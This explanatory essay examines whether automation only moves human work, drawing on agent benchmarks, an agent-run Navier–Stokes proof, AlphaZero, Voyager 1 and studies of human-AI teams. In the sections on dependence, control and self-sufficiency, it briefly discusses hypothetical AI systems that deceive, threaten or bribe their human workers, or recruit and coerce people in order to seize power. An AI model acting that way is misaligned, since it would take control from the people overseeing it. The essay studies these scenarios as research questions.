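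The client still has to find out which projects succeeded. At a 15.8% success rate, someone would have to examine more than six deliverables for each acceptable one, and at 41.3%, between two and three. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, so each acceptable result could cost about $950 at the lower rate, well above the average project's value of $600. At the higher rate, the same budget would bring the cost to about $360. These figures leave out the time spent checking, which could be considerable if the work contains convincing fakes like GPT-5.5's bathroom picture.

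The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents' success rate did not fall as the time a professional needed for a job went up. The agents could finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. The work left for people in the near future may therefore be a scattered mix of short and long tasks, which is harder to plan a career around than if agents did the short jobs and people did the long ones.

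Agents do less well on work that depends on knowing an organisation. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades their work by the standards it applies to people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which covers a later round of tests, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models, including those two, met the standard for an employee. (GPT-6.2 Astra is an OpenAI model.)

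A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because someone has to find and fix the missing third and sometimes redo parts that depended on it. The freelance projects come with a written brief and all the necessary files, while Epoch's tasks require the model to gather the context itself. People who write good briefs therefore do part of the work that makes an agent look self-sufficient.

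### AI research at Anthropic

AI companies are also using agents to develop new AI, where a shrinking human share of the work would matter most. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how far this had gone at Anthropic. It reviewed performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up.

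The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

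Even a confirmed doubling would measure output, not human work. As with the Perseverance rover, each step of progress can take less human work while the team stays just as busy. The assessment is good evidence that agents now do a valuable part of AI research, but it doesn't show that the company needs fewer people to do the rest.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most impressive case of agents working with little help is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, about 10,000 of the company's agents took 88 hours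 to prove that a flow can break down this way when a smooth force acts on the fluid. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent a further 17 hours turning the proof into a form that Lean, a program for checking proofs, could verify.

OpenAI's researchers chose the problem. They had heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, so they tried their newest model on all those still open and on some easier problems. They also wrote the prompts, asking some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

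The researchers also steered the work as it progressed. After nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new solution to build on. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents, and passed those ideas to the other groups. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. When a better-trained version of the model became available partway through, they switched the agents to it.

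OpenAI built the system and paid for it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the output from all the problems attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, which comes to $6.5 million at that price. At that cost, few mathematicians could have given the agents the same goal, however well they understood the problem.

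People had also decided what would count as success long before the agents started. The Clay Institute's official description lists four statements, any of which would settle the question, and the agents proved two of them. Lean can check each step of the proof, but someone has to make sure that the statement in Lean means the same as the official one. A clear goal and a reliable check made the problem unusually suitable for agents, and they also make agents easier to train on mathematics than on management.

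People made nearly all of the choices in the run, although the agents did nearly all of the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as "autonomous AI agents" under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. That is accurate if "autonomous" means self-sufficient, because the guidance during the run drew on the agents' own results and so probably added little mathematics that they lacked. The guidance may still have mattered a great deal, because it determined what thousands of agents worked on. OpenAI did not run a comparison without it, so nobody can tell whether the agents would have found the proof on their own, or how much longer they would have taken.

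Credit for the proof is also disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking on the proof after it learned that he and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

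## Is it true that automation only moves the human role?

Someone who accepts the redistribution claim would count the Navier–Stokes proof, along with the taxis and the rovers, as another case of human work that moved. Their reasoning has three premises:

- People supply every machine's goals, data and parts.
- Every deployed system that anyone has studied needs people to handle exceptions and keep it running.
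- Automating a task creates new tasks for people.

The conclusion of this argument is that no system is or ever will be fully autonomous. Mindell and the Defense Science Board each defend parts of the argument, but neither sets it out in full.

### Goals, data and parts

The premise is true of physical parts, since people still help mine the metal and make the chips in every machine now in use. But it is false of training data, and the best-known counterexample is AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learned chess without seeing any human games.

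*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess by playing both sides of each game. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win, and a search procedure used those estimates to simulate 800 lines of play before each move. The training software then adjusted the network so that its forecasts better matched the actual results and its move estimates better matched those produced by the search. The network began with random settings, so its first games were more or less random. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second, so nobody could have judged them one by one. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program that relied on knowledge from human grandmasters. The fully trained version played Stockfish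 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the rest.

DeepMind still supplied a lot, including the rules, a grid representation of the board, and a maximum game length. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) objected to DeepMind's claim that its game programs started from a blank slate, pointing out that programmers had built in the search procedure and adapted the design to each game. He was right, but people made these contributions to the design once, before training began, whereas data workers have to keep labelling and ranking.

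Software has since taken over some of the design too. In work by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), also at DeepMind, software discovered the rule that an agent uses to learn from experience, which human experts usually work out by trial and error. The rule started random and improved as a large population of agents tried it in different games. It came to outperform many rules designed by people. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that sets itself reasoning tasks, solves them and learns from both, without any tasks written by people. But that model had already learned from human text, so the premise about data is closer to the truth for language models than for board games.

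People did set the goals in all of these systems. DeepMind's researchers trained AlphaZero to win by scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

### Exceptions and upkeep

Waymo's taxis, Perseverance and Baemin's delivery robots all need people to handle exceptions, but they all work in places where something unexpected can happen. The rules of chess cover every possible position, so a chess program never encounters a situation its designers failed to allow for.

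A physical example is the instrument pack on a weather balloon, which radios back temperature, pressure and humidity for about two hours, until the balloon bursts. People have to keep the weather service going, and they launch another pack if one fails, but nobody sends it instructions or repairs it between launch and landing.

The sample of studied systems is also skewed, because researchers have little reason to write about the human role in a machine where that role is dull or absent. Bradshaw and colleagues make the more careful claim that virtually all of the most challenging deployments have involved people in crucial roles, and they accept that minimising human involvement can make sense for some factory jobs. Their claim fits the evidence better, but it can't support a conclusion about every system.

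### New tasks for people

Bradshaw and colleagues also explain why automation tends to create work. A designer who automates one part of a job changes how all the other parts depend on each other. Somebody now has to prepare the machine's inputs, check its output and notice when it has failed. Their explanation makes the third premise very plausible for most workplaces, but it doesn't show how much new work there will be.

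Suppose automating 100 hours of work creates 30 hours of new work, and engineers later automate that with the same result. The second round leaves 9 hours, the third 2.7, and the fifth about 15 minutes. In general, if every automated hour creates *r* new hours, the fraction left after *n* rounds is *r* to the power *n*, which shrinks towards zero whenever *r* is less than 1. Human work would only move, rather than shrink, if *r* were at least 1. The estimate that robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76% implies an *r* between 0.24 and 0.43 for that work.

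This model is too simple in two ways. The tasks left over are often the hardest to automate, so the next round of automation may not come for a long time. And a cheaper service attracts more use, which can cancel out the saving. Both are good reasons to expect people to remain in most systems for years, but they don't show that people always will.

### From "is" to "will be"

Even if all three premises were true today, the conclusion about the future would need further support. Mindell based his conclusion on 40 years of examples, and his forecast for driverless cars has already proved partly wrong.

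The best historical evidence for the redistribution claim may come from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who expects the claim to fail. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she points out that removing everyone from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100%, even after centuries of mechanisation. Tractors and combine harvesters have enormously increased what a farmer can produce, but they would sit idle if nobody could farm.

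A long run of 100% losses is weaker evidence than it looks. If making a product takes ten steps, each of which needs the one before, and machines can do only nine of them, output without people is zero. It stays at zero until machines can also do the tenth step, and may then jump. We would therefore expect the same run of losses whether automating that step was a year away or impossible.

Cotra uses the same measure to define three milestones. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can just barely produce something alone, "parity" when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. She thinks chess is already at supremacy, because a person paired with a strong program can at best defer to it on every move.

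Her measure also shows that the size of the human role depends on how it is measured. People might do only 1% of the work in a factory, counted in hours, and still be essential to all of its output. A manager adding up wages would call their role tiny, but a manager planning for a strike would not. The redistribution claim is only that the role exists, so it is compatible with either description.

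### Five versions of the claim

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. They need very different evidence to refute them.

| Version | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | People made every machine, or made the machines that made it | A machine with no people anywhere in its history |
| Exceptions | Every machine sometimes needs a person to resolve a problem | A machine that does its task for a stated time, in stated conditions, with no help even when things go wrong |
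| Upkeep | Every machine depends on people for power, parts and repairs | Machines that supply and repair themselves for much longer than their parts last |
| Goals | People set every machine's final goals | A machine that pursues a final goal that no person gave it |
| Accountability | A person or organisation always answers for what a machine does | A society that holds the machine itself to account, or nobody |

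The accountability version differs from the others because it describes a human practice. Bradshaw and colleagues state it firmly, writing that "only people are held responsible for consequences". No improvement in machines could refute this on its own, since people would also have to change their laws and habits. It also tells us very little about how a machine operates, because the owner of a machine that needed no help for a century could still be liable for it. (Who should be held to account is a separate question.)

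Training could give an agent a final goal that none of its developers intended. That would refute the claim that people always choose a machine's goals, although the agent would not have chosen that goal either.

### Makers and parents

The claim is true if it means that every autonomous system originates with people. Even if robots designed a factory and other robots built it, the history of those robots would lead back to people.

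But it proves little about autonomy, because people have origins too. An adult learned to speak from her parents, eats what farmers grow and drives on roads that other people maintain, yet nobody concludes that she can't run her own life. If having makers ruled out autonomy, no human would be autonomous either, and the word couldn't distinguish people from machines. Built-in structure doesn't rule out autonomy either. Marcus himself argues that babies are born with a great deal of it, and he wanted AI researchers to build in more.

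Engineers make a machine for a purpose, whereas parents don't usually have a child to get a job done. This difference concerns where goals come from, so an objection based on it belongs to the goals version.

AlphaZero is consistent with the origin version but refutes the exceptions version, at least for chess. It does not refute the upkeep version, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games, and people had to make those chips and keep them powered. People also chose which game it would learn. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

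### Voyager 1

NASA launched the space probe Voyager 1 in 1977, and nobody has touched it since. It reached a distance of one light-day from Earth in November 2026 (Gohd, 2026, *1 light-day from Earth!*, Space.com). A command takes 24 hours to arrive and the reply takes another 24, so nobody can steer the probe in real time.

Voyager's engineers prepared the probe to run without them. The *Voyager 30 Year Plan* describes on-board software that responds automatically to specific faults, and a stored sequence of commands to keep the probe operating if it can no longer receive new ones. Its power comes from the heat of decaying plutonium, so it has never needed refuelling.

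Even so, people have rescued the mission from faults that the software couldn't fix. In November 2023 the probe began to send back meaningless data. NASA says that engineers repairing such an old machine often have to consult decades-old documents, written by people who did not anticipate today's problems. They traced this fault to a failed memory chip. They split the affected software into pieces and moved them to other parts of the memory, as Space Daily describes, and readable data returned in April 2024. Later that year, after engineers switched on a heater, the probe's fault protection turned off its main transmitter, and NASA reports that the team had to turn the transmitter back on. The probe had stopped sending data again when it passed the one-light-day mark. Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026) reported on 20 November that it had sent only a plain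 radio tone for six days.

Voyager 1 has gone 49 years without a spare part or a physical repair. This refutes the upkeep version of the claim for hardware over that period, but not indefinitely, because the probe's power supply is running down. NASA expects it to keep working until at least 2027 (Howell, 2026, *What's next for NASA interstellar Voyager 1 probe after passing 1 light-day*).

Whether the probe needs people to handle exceptions depends on its task. Without engineers, it could probably have kept flying and transmitting for years, but it would have failed in 2023 if its task was to send scientists usable measurements.

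### Dependence and control

A machine depends on people if it would stop working without them, and people control it if they can decide what it does. Dependence and control often go together, but either can exist without the other. A hospital depends on the staff of the local power station, who have no say in which patients it treats. A solar-powered garden light works without anyone's help, but people can still switch it off.

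The redistribution claim is about whether AI systems depend on people, so it could be entirely true in a world where people had lost control. The journalist Timothy B. Lee describes such a world in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk. An AI would run the whole society and make the important decisions, while people wearing cameras and earpieces did the physical work it assigned. People would have a huge role in that society, but it would consist of following orders. Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with it.

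People have some leverage over an AI that depends on them. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed the people who run the power grid and make computer chips would destroy the system that sustains it. Much of what those people know exists only in their heads, so the AI would take a big risk by assuming it could do their jobs. This is a good reason for an AI to keep them alive, but a much weaker reason to obey them. They could use their leverage only if they knew something was wrong and could stop work together. An AI that deceived, threatened or paid them might keep them working for a long time.

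### Machines that mine, build and repair themselves

The upkeep version would be false in an economy where machines did all the work of sustaining themselves. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) imagines a population of AI systems, together with the power plants, chip factories and robots that support it. She counts the population as self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

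This would require robots that could repair the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, the AIs would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. As easy sources of materials ran out, they would have to find others, which Cotra expects to require new science. She wrote that AI systems clearly lacked these abilities in January 2026, but that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

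Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. He and Cotra disagree mainly about physical work. A humanoid robot is of little use if an elbow motor wears out after a week, and Lee thinks engineers are far from matching the durability of a human body, which can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Cotra thinks poor control software is a bigger obstacle than robots' bodies, and she expects the software to improve quickly as companies train robots on physical tasks.

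They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee asks how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if all their staff disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it could take decades, because thousands of workers know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could recover the rest by trial and error.

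Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because simple robots with a human helper are cheaper than a robot that can do everything. A mine in Chile would still need someone on site. If machines did 99% of the work that a billion people do now, the remaining 1% would add up to ten million full-time jobs.

This is a strong argument that the human role will last longer than in most forecasts. But it rests on costs, which can change, and Lee doesn't claim that the role will last forever. He says that smart enough AI would probably find a way to do without people. So the two differ greatly on timing, and neither gives a reason to think that a self-sustaining economy of machines is impossible. The upkeep version of the claim seems true now and likely to stay true for years, but nobody has shown that it must.

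Cotra would like someone to track how many people it takes to sustain AI, which she guesses is tens of millions today. She argues that a fall to a few thousand would matter enormously, because an AI trying to seize power might be able to recruit or coerce that many. The claim that automation only moves the human role would be equally true before and after that fall.

### Two coherent goals

Whether people will build a fully autonomous machine is a separate question from whether full autonomy is a coherent design goal. A goal is coherent if a designer can describe success without contradicting herself.

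Unaided operation is clearly a usable design goal, because an engineer can name the task, the conditions and the length of time, and then test the machine, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. It stops being usable only if she leaves out the conditions, since nobody could test a machine that was supposed never to need help with anything.

Designing a machine that has never needed people is a contradictory goal, because a designer can't build a machine that nobody built. Cotra's definition avoids this because it covers only what would happen if people disappeared from now on. That goal is coherent, but it is hard to see why anyone would want all of it. A town's residents would be glad of a water supply that repaired itself for a hundred years, but they would still want to decide how much water to pump and to be able to shut off the pumps. Removing human labour and removing human control are separate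 aims, and nearly all the benefits that companies promise come from removing the labour.

### A machine that chooses its own final goals

The idea of choosing one's own goals comes from moral philosophy. The word "autonomy" combines the Greek for "self" and "law", and Immanuel Kant used it in 1785 for the capacity to give oneself the law. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that engineers use the word in an oddly weak sense, for a machine that works out for itself how to reach a goal set by someone else. He reserves "full autonomy" for an agent that chooses its own final goal, such as gaining knowledge or bringing about justice.

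Many writers on the risks of AI have thought that a rational machine could never change its own final goal. Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument. A rational agent judges every possible action by how well it serves the agent's final goal. Giving up that goal would make it less likely to be achieved, so the agent will never choose to do so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is a superintelligent AI whose final goal is to make paper clips, and which continues until it has converted the whole universe into them.

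Totschnig makes two main objections. One is that an agent's goal depends on how it understands the world, and so can shift as it learns. A paper-clip AI would have to decide whether an object still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. If it decided not, it would stop well before turning the whole universe into paper clips. More precise definitions help only partly, because they depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. A docttoday with instructions from 1800 to protect the patient's "vital force" would have to either ignore them or guess what their writer would have wanted had he known modern biology.

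Totschnig's other objection is that a generally intelligent AI would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal gets its authority from some value behind it, and would reject a goal it found had no such value. He concludes that both the fear of a paper-clip AI and the hope of keeping a superhuman AI under our control are unfounded.

The objection about meaning is the better of the two because it shows that fixing the wording of a goal doesn't determine what an agent will do. But an AI that reinterprets its instructions may still be trying to follow them, much as a judge can apply an old constitution to a new case without rewriting it. Totschnig counts such reinterpretation as full autonomy for practical purposes, which seems generous.

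He describes the objection about values as incontrovertible, but understanding that a goal has no justification doesn't mean giving it up. An anthropologist can understand why a religious rule binds believers without feeling bound by it, and a smoker can be convinced that he has no good reason to smoke and still smoke. An AI might understand the philosophy of value perfectly and go on making paper clips. His arguments support his more modest claim, that an AI may change its final goal, but they don't justify dismissing the fear that it won't.

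Totschnig thinks his opponents are wrong to imagine future AI as a more powerful version of today's machines. Segerdahl (2022), who edits a research ethics blog at Uppsala University, replies that people in the debate then replace one human self-image with another, by assuming that our own general intelligence is the right one to project onto AI. He asks whether projecting any such image is a meaningful aim. That seems a fair criticism of the objection about values in particular, which relies heavily on how thoughtful people treat their goals.

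Even if a machine could choose its own final goals, an engineer couldn't aim for one that both chooses freely and has a guaranteed purpose. If she settles in advance what it will choose, the goals are really hers, and if she doesn't, she can't say what the machine is for.

Robotics researchers already face a milder form of this. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots that invent their own goals to learn as much as possible. Their designers have to give up some control over what the robots learn and which goals they pursue, though people still give the overall instruction to learn. van Lier and colleagues note that developers mostly build robots for a specific purpose, which requires much less autonomy.

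One possible reply to the dilemma is that someone can shape an agent's choices without making them, as parents do. They give a child a language, habits and a sense of right and wrong, and the child may still choose a life they would never have picked. A designer might similarly train an AI to be much more likely to care about people while leaving the final choice open.

Defenders of the finality argument would reject the comparison. They think people change direction because their minds are a muddle of instincts and social influences with no single overriding goal, whereas engineers can program a machine properly. This view was more convincing when it was natural to picture an AI with a goal written into its code. Developers now train a language model on huge amounts of text and many thousands of judgements about its answers, and no line of code states its final goal. This training is still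 very different from bringing up a child, but it leaves more room for the same kind of muddle.

So the reply seems to succeed only partly. Trying to create an agent that will choose for itself makes sense, just as having a child does, but demanding a guarantee of what the agent will choose does not. A designer can only influence that choice, and even 95% confidence that a machine will decide to respect people leaves a one in twenty chance that it won't.

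Kant's own theory offers a possible way round this. He thought that reason leads all autonomous beings to give themselves the same moral law, which includes respect for persons. If he was right, a designer could predict what a fully autonomous AI would choose without having fixed it, just as we can predict that any competent mathematician will agree that 17 is prime. But as Totschnig points out, where values come from is one of the big unsolved problems of philosophy. If they come from each agent's own will, the AI could settle on almost anything, so a designer who relied on Kant's answer would be risking a great deal.

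Parents accept a similar uncertainty, but they usually want their child to have a life of its own, and the child shares their basic needs and feelings. A company that builds an AI usually wants it to do a job. A child who turns out badly is one person, but a company may run millions of copies of the same model, and a bad choice of goals could appear in all of them at once.

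## Does keeping people in the system improve results?

Most automated systems still need people, but that doesn't mean the people make them work better. A company may keep a supervisor only because its software can't yet do the whole job. Or it may assume that a person and a machine together will make fewer mistakes than either would alone. Researchers can test that assumption.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants, is the classic warning against that assumption. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, which tend to be the hard ones. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

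Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice. When an experienced operator changes the setting of a process, she makes a few small moves and the output settles smoothly at the new level, while a novice overshoots in both directions. An expert who spends years watching a machine do this may become a novice again, yet she needs more skill than usual because she takes over only when something is already wrong. She also lacks context about what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for it, but nobody can do that in an emergency.

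Watching is no easier, since experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called judging the computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator if engineers installed it because it makes better decisions than she does.

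Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She expected people to remain, partly because some tasks would cost too much to automate and partly because the public would reject dangerous systems that ran without people. Her paper therefore supports designing the operator's job much more carefully rather than abolishing it.

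### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the French air accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was on a rest break, leaving two surprised co-pilots to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled. Its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It hit the water four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

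The original fault was brief, with the left speed display wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61 seconds. The crew mainly needed to keep the plane's angle and engine power steady until the readings came back.

Bainbridge's paper describes much of what went wrong. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or handling unreliable speed readings there, and their normal work gave them no practice because the autopilot flew the plane at that height. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. On the night of the crash, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and neither mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He had missed everything that led up to the stall, and the others had no time to explain it.

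The design of the cockpit made the handover harder. The computers had rejected the speed readings, but no message on the crew's screens identified this as the cause of the other failures. Guide bars on the main display vanished and reappeared several times, and sometimes indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even though the plane was still stalled.

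The crash is strong evidence that a sudden handover to unpractised people can be disastrous, but weaker evidence about whether pilots make flying safer overall. Other crews had met the same fault without crashing, including some that also dismissed the stall warning as false. Investigators also write long reports about accidents but much shorter ones, if any, about flights that a pilot saved.

It also suggests two opposite remedies: airlines could train pilots better for this failure, as the BEA recommended, or engineers could automate the response to it. The BEA notes that even without the autopilot, the plane would have stayed practically level if nobody had moved the nose up or down, unless the turbulence was severe. So software that held everything steady for a minute might have made the handover unnecessary.

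In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash of AF447, overturning a 2023 acquittal. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court blamed the companies for not dealing sooner with known risks, including iced-up probes and inadequate pilot training. Both companies have repeatedly denied the charges, and Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) says the legal battle was likely to continue.

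### Do supervisors lose their skills?

In September 2026 Uber launched a self-driving taxi service in London with 15 cars and safety drivers on board. A commentary from Bangor University applies Bainbridge's argument to these drivers: the better the software drives, the less they have to do, and the less practice they get for taking over within seconds.

The worry about losing skill seems reasonable, but lapses in attention are probably a bigger problem, at least at first. An airline pilot has no everyday way to practise flying by hand at 35,000 feet. A safety driver can keep up her driving in her own car, but nobody can practise staying alert through a whole shift in which nothing happens.

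The best-known recent evidence of lost skill is a study of colonoscopies. After clinics began to use AI, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the objections to this study. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect the detection rate. The average number of growths found per colonoscopy also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

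Margondai and colleagues consider aviation the best-established case. Automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. If so, Bainbridge was right about diagnosis but too pessimistic about manual control, and pilots who practise only manual landings are neglecting the skills that automation weakens.

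Some evidence suggests that tools can also leave skills intact or even improve them. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that pupils who used calculators got better at arithmetic and problem solving. But a pupil with a calculator still has to decide which numbers to multiply, while a safety driver may do nothing for hours. The calculator findings therefore probably apply better to tools that do part of a job than to systems that do nearly all of it.

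### Augmentation and synergy

Experiments can measure whether people and AI do better together, but this takes two comparisons that are easy to confuse. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, while synergy means that the pair does better than either would alone. A weak chess player who copies an engine's moves gets a lot of augmentation but no synergy, because the engine would have played just as well without her.

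The largest review so far, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. It expresses each result as *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

People with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.53, or 5.3 points on that test. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an average *g* of −0.35, or 3.5 points below. The same team's 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern (0.64 and −0.23) in an almost entirely different set of experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. In that review, combining the two tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better.

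A person can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI reads 100 scans for signs of a disease and gets 90 right. A doctor overrules it on 15 of them, correcting four errors but changing 11 right answers to wrong ones, so the pair gets 83 right. She would help only if more than half of her changes were right, which gets harder as the AI improves because there are fewer errors to find. The remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus was not loading children made the same kind of mistake.

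Vaccaro and colleagues found better results for both augmentation and synergy when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks. This may be because a person who does her own part of a job has fewer chances to overrule the AI when it is right. But the comparison was between different experiments, so the jobs that researchers chose to divide may have suited collaboration better. People and AI also still have to coordinate the work they divide. Bainbridge had warned that giving each side the tasks it does best ignores how the two will work together and how people will keep up their skills.

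The finding about synergy is based on 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone, and those that did may be unusual. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. AI agents carried out the review, from finding papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They describe this as a sanity check, so a larger audit could change the exact figures.

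The standard for synergy is also demanding in practice, because it compares the combination with whichever performer turned out to be better. A hospital has to choose between its doctors and its software before it has those results. If it doesn't know which is better, a combination that performs slightly worse than the better one could still be a sensible choice.

### Which questions should people answer?

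One way to avoid bad corrections is to ask people only when the AI is likely to be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried this on questions about science, facts, long documents and whether someone in a conversation was being deceptive. More than 420 people recruited online answered the questions, and so did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. A routing rule then chose between the human and AI answers based on how confident each side was.

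People and the AI together scored 69.3% on a test of 952 questions, against 68.9% for the AI alone, a gain of about four questions. People alone got 49.9% right, even when the researchers took the majority answer of several participants.

The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for deciding when to ask a person would have reached only about 78%. The actual rule missed most of that possible gain because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

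Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, they did not do significantly better than before, which is discouraging for anyone who wants people to catch an AI's mistakes.

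Detecting deception is probably the task most relevant to overseeing AI. On one of the three sets of questions about it, people scored 83.3% and the model scored 81.7%, but the set had only 60 questions, so the difference was a single answer.

These figures don't carry over directly to experts or to the best current models. The participants, who were not specialists, scored 44.3% on a set of very hard science questions, while specialists with doctorates scored 65% on the larger collection the questions came from. Experts would probably know more of the answers that the AI missed, but today's best models are far stronger than GPT-5-mini and would miss fewer. The share of questions where a person could help might therefore be larger or smaller than 8.9%.

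### Human-computer chess teams

Chess was once the favourite example of synergy. After Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, he promoted a form of chess in which a person plays with a computer's help. People call such a team a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature. He argued that human intuition and machine calculation together could often beat a grandmaster or a computer alone. Mindell was still using the example in 2017.

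At first, there was good evidence from chess that keeping people in the system improves results. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were open to people, programs, and teams of both, known as centaurs. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, note that a centaur team consistently took first place, even though the programs were already better than any human.

The teams' advantage may have been small even then. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis from around 2013, used a later, stronger engine to judge about 850 freestyle performances and a similar number by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the engine's preferred moves, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers' errors.

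Shoresh and Loewenstein used a simulation to study what the human partner might have contributed. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, which had learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. The two were about equally strong at first, scoring 40% and 35% of the points against a common opponent. The team scored 54% with a manager trained to recognise which partner to trust in which positions, and 50% with a manager that was much better at chess but had no such training. This suggests that knowing the partners' strengths may matter more than being good at chess.

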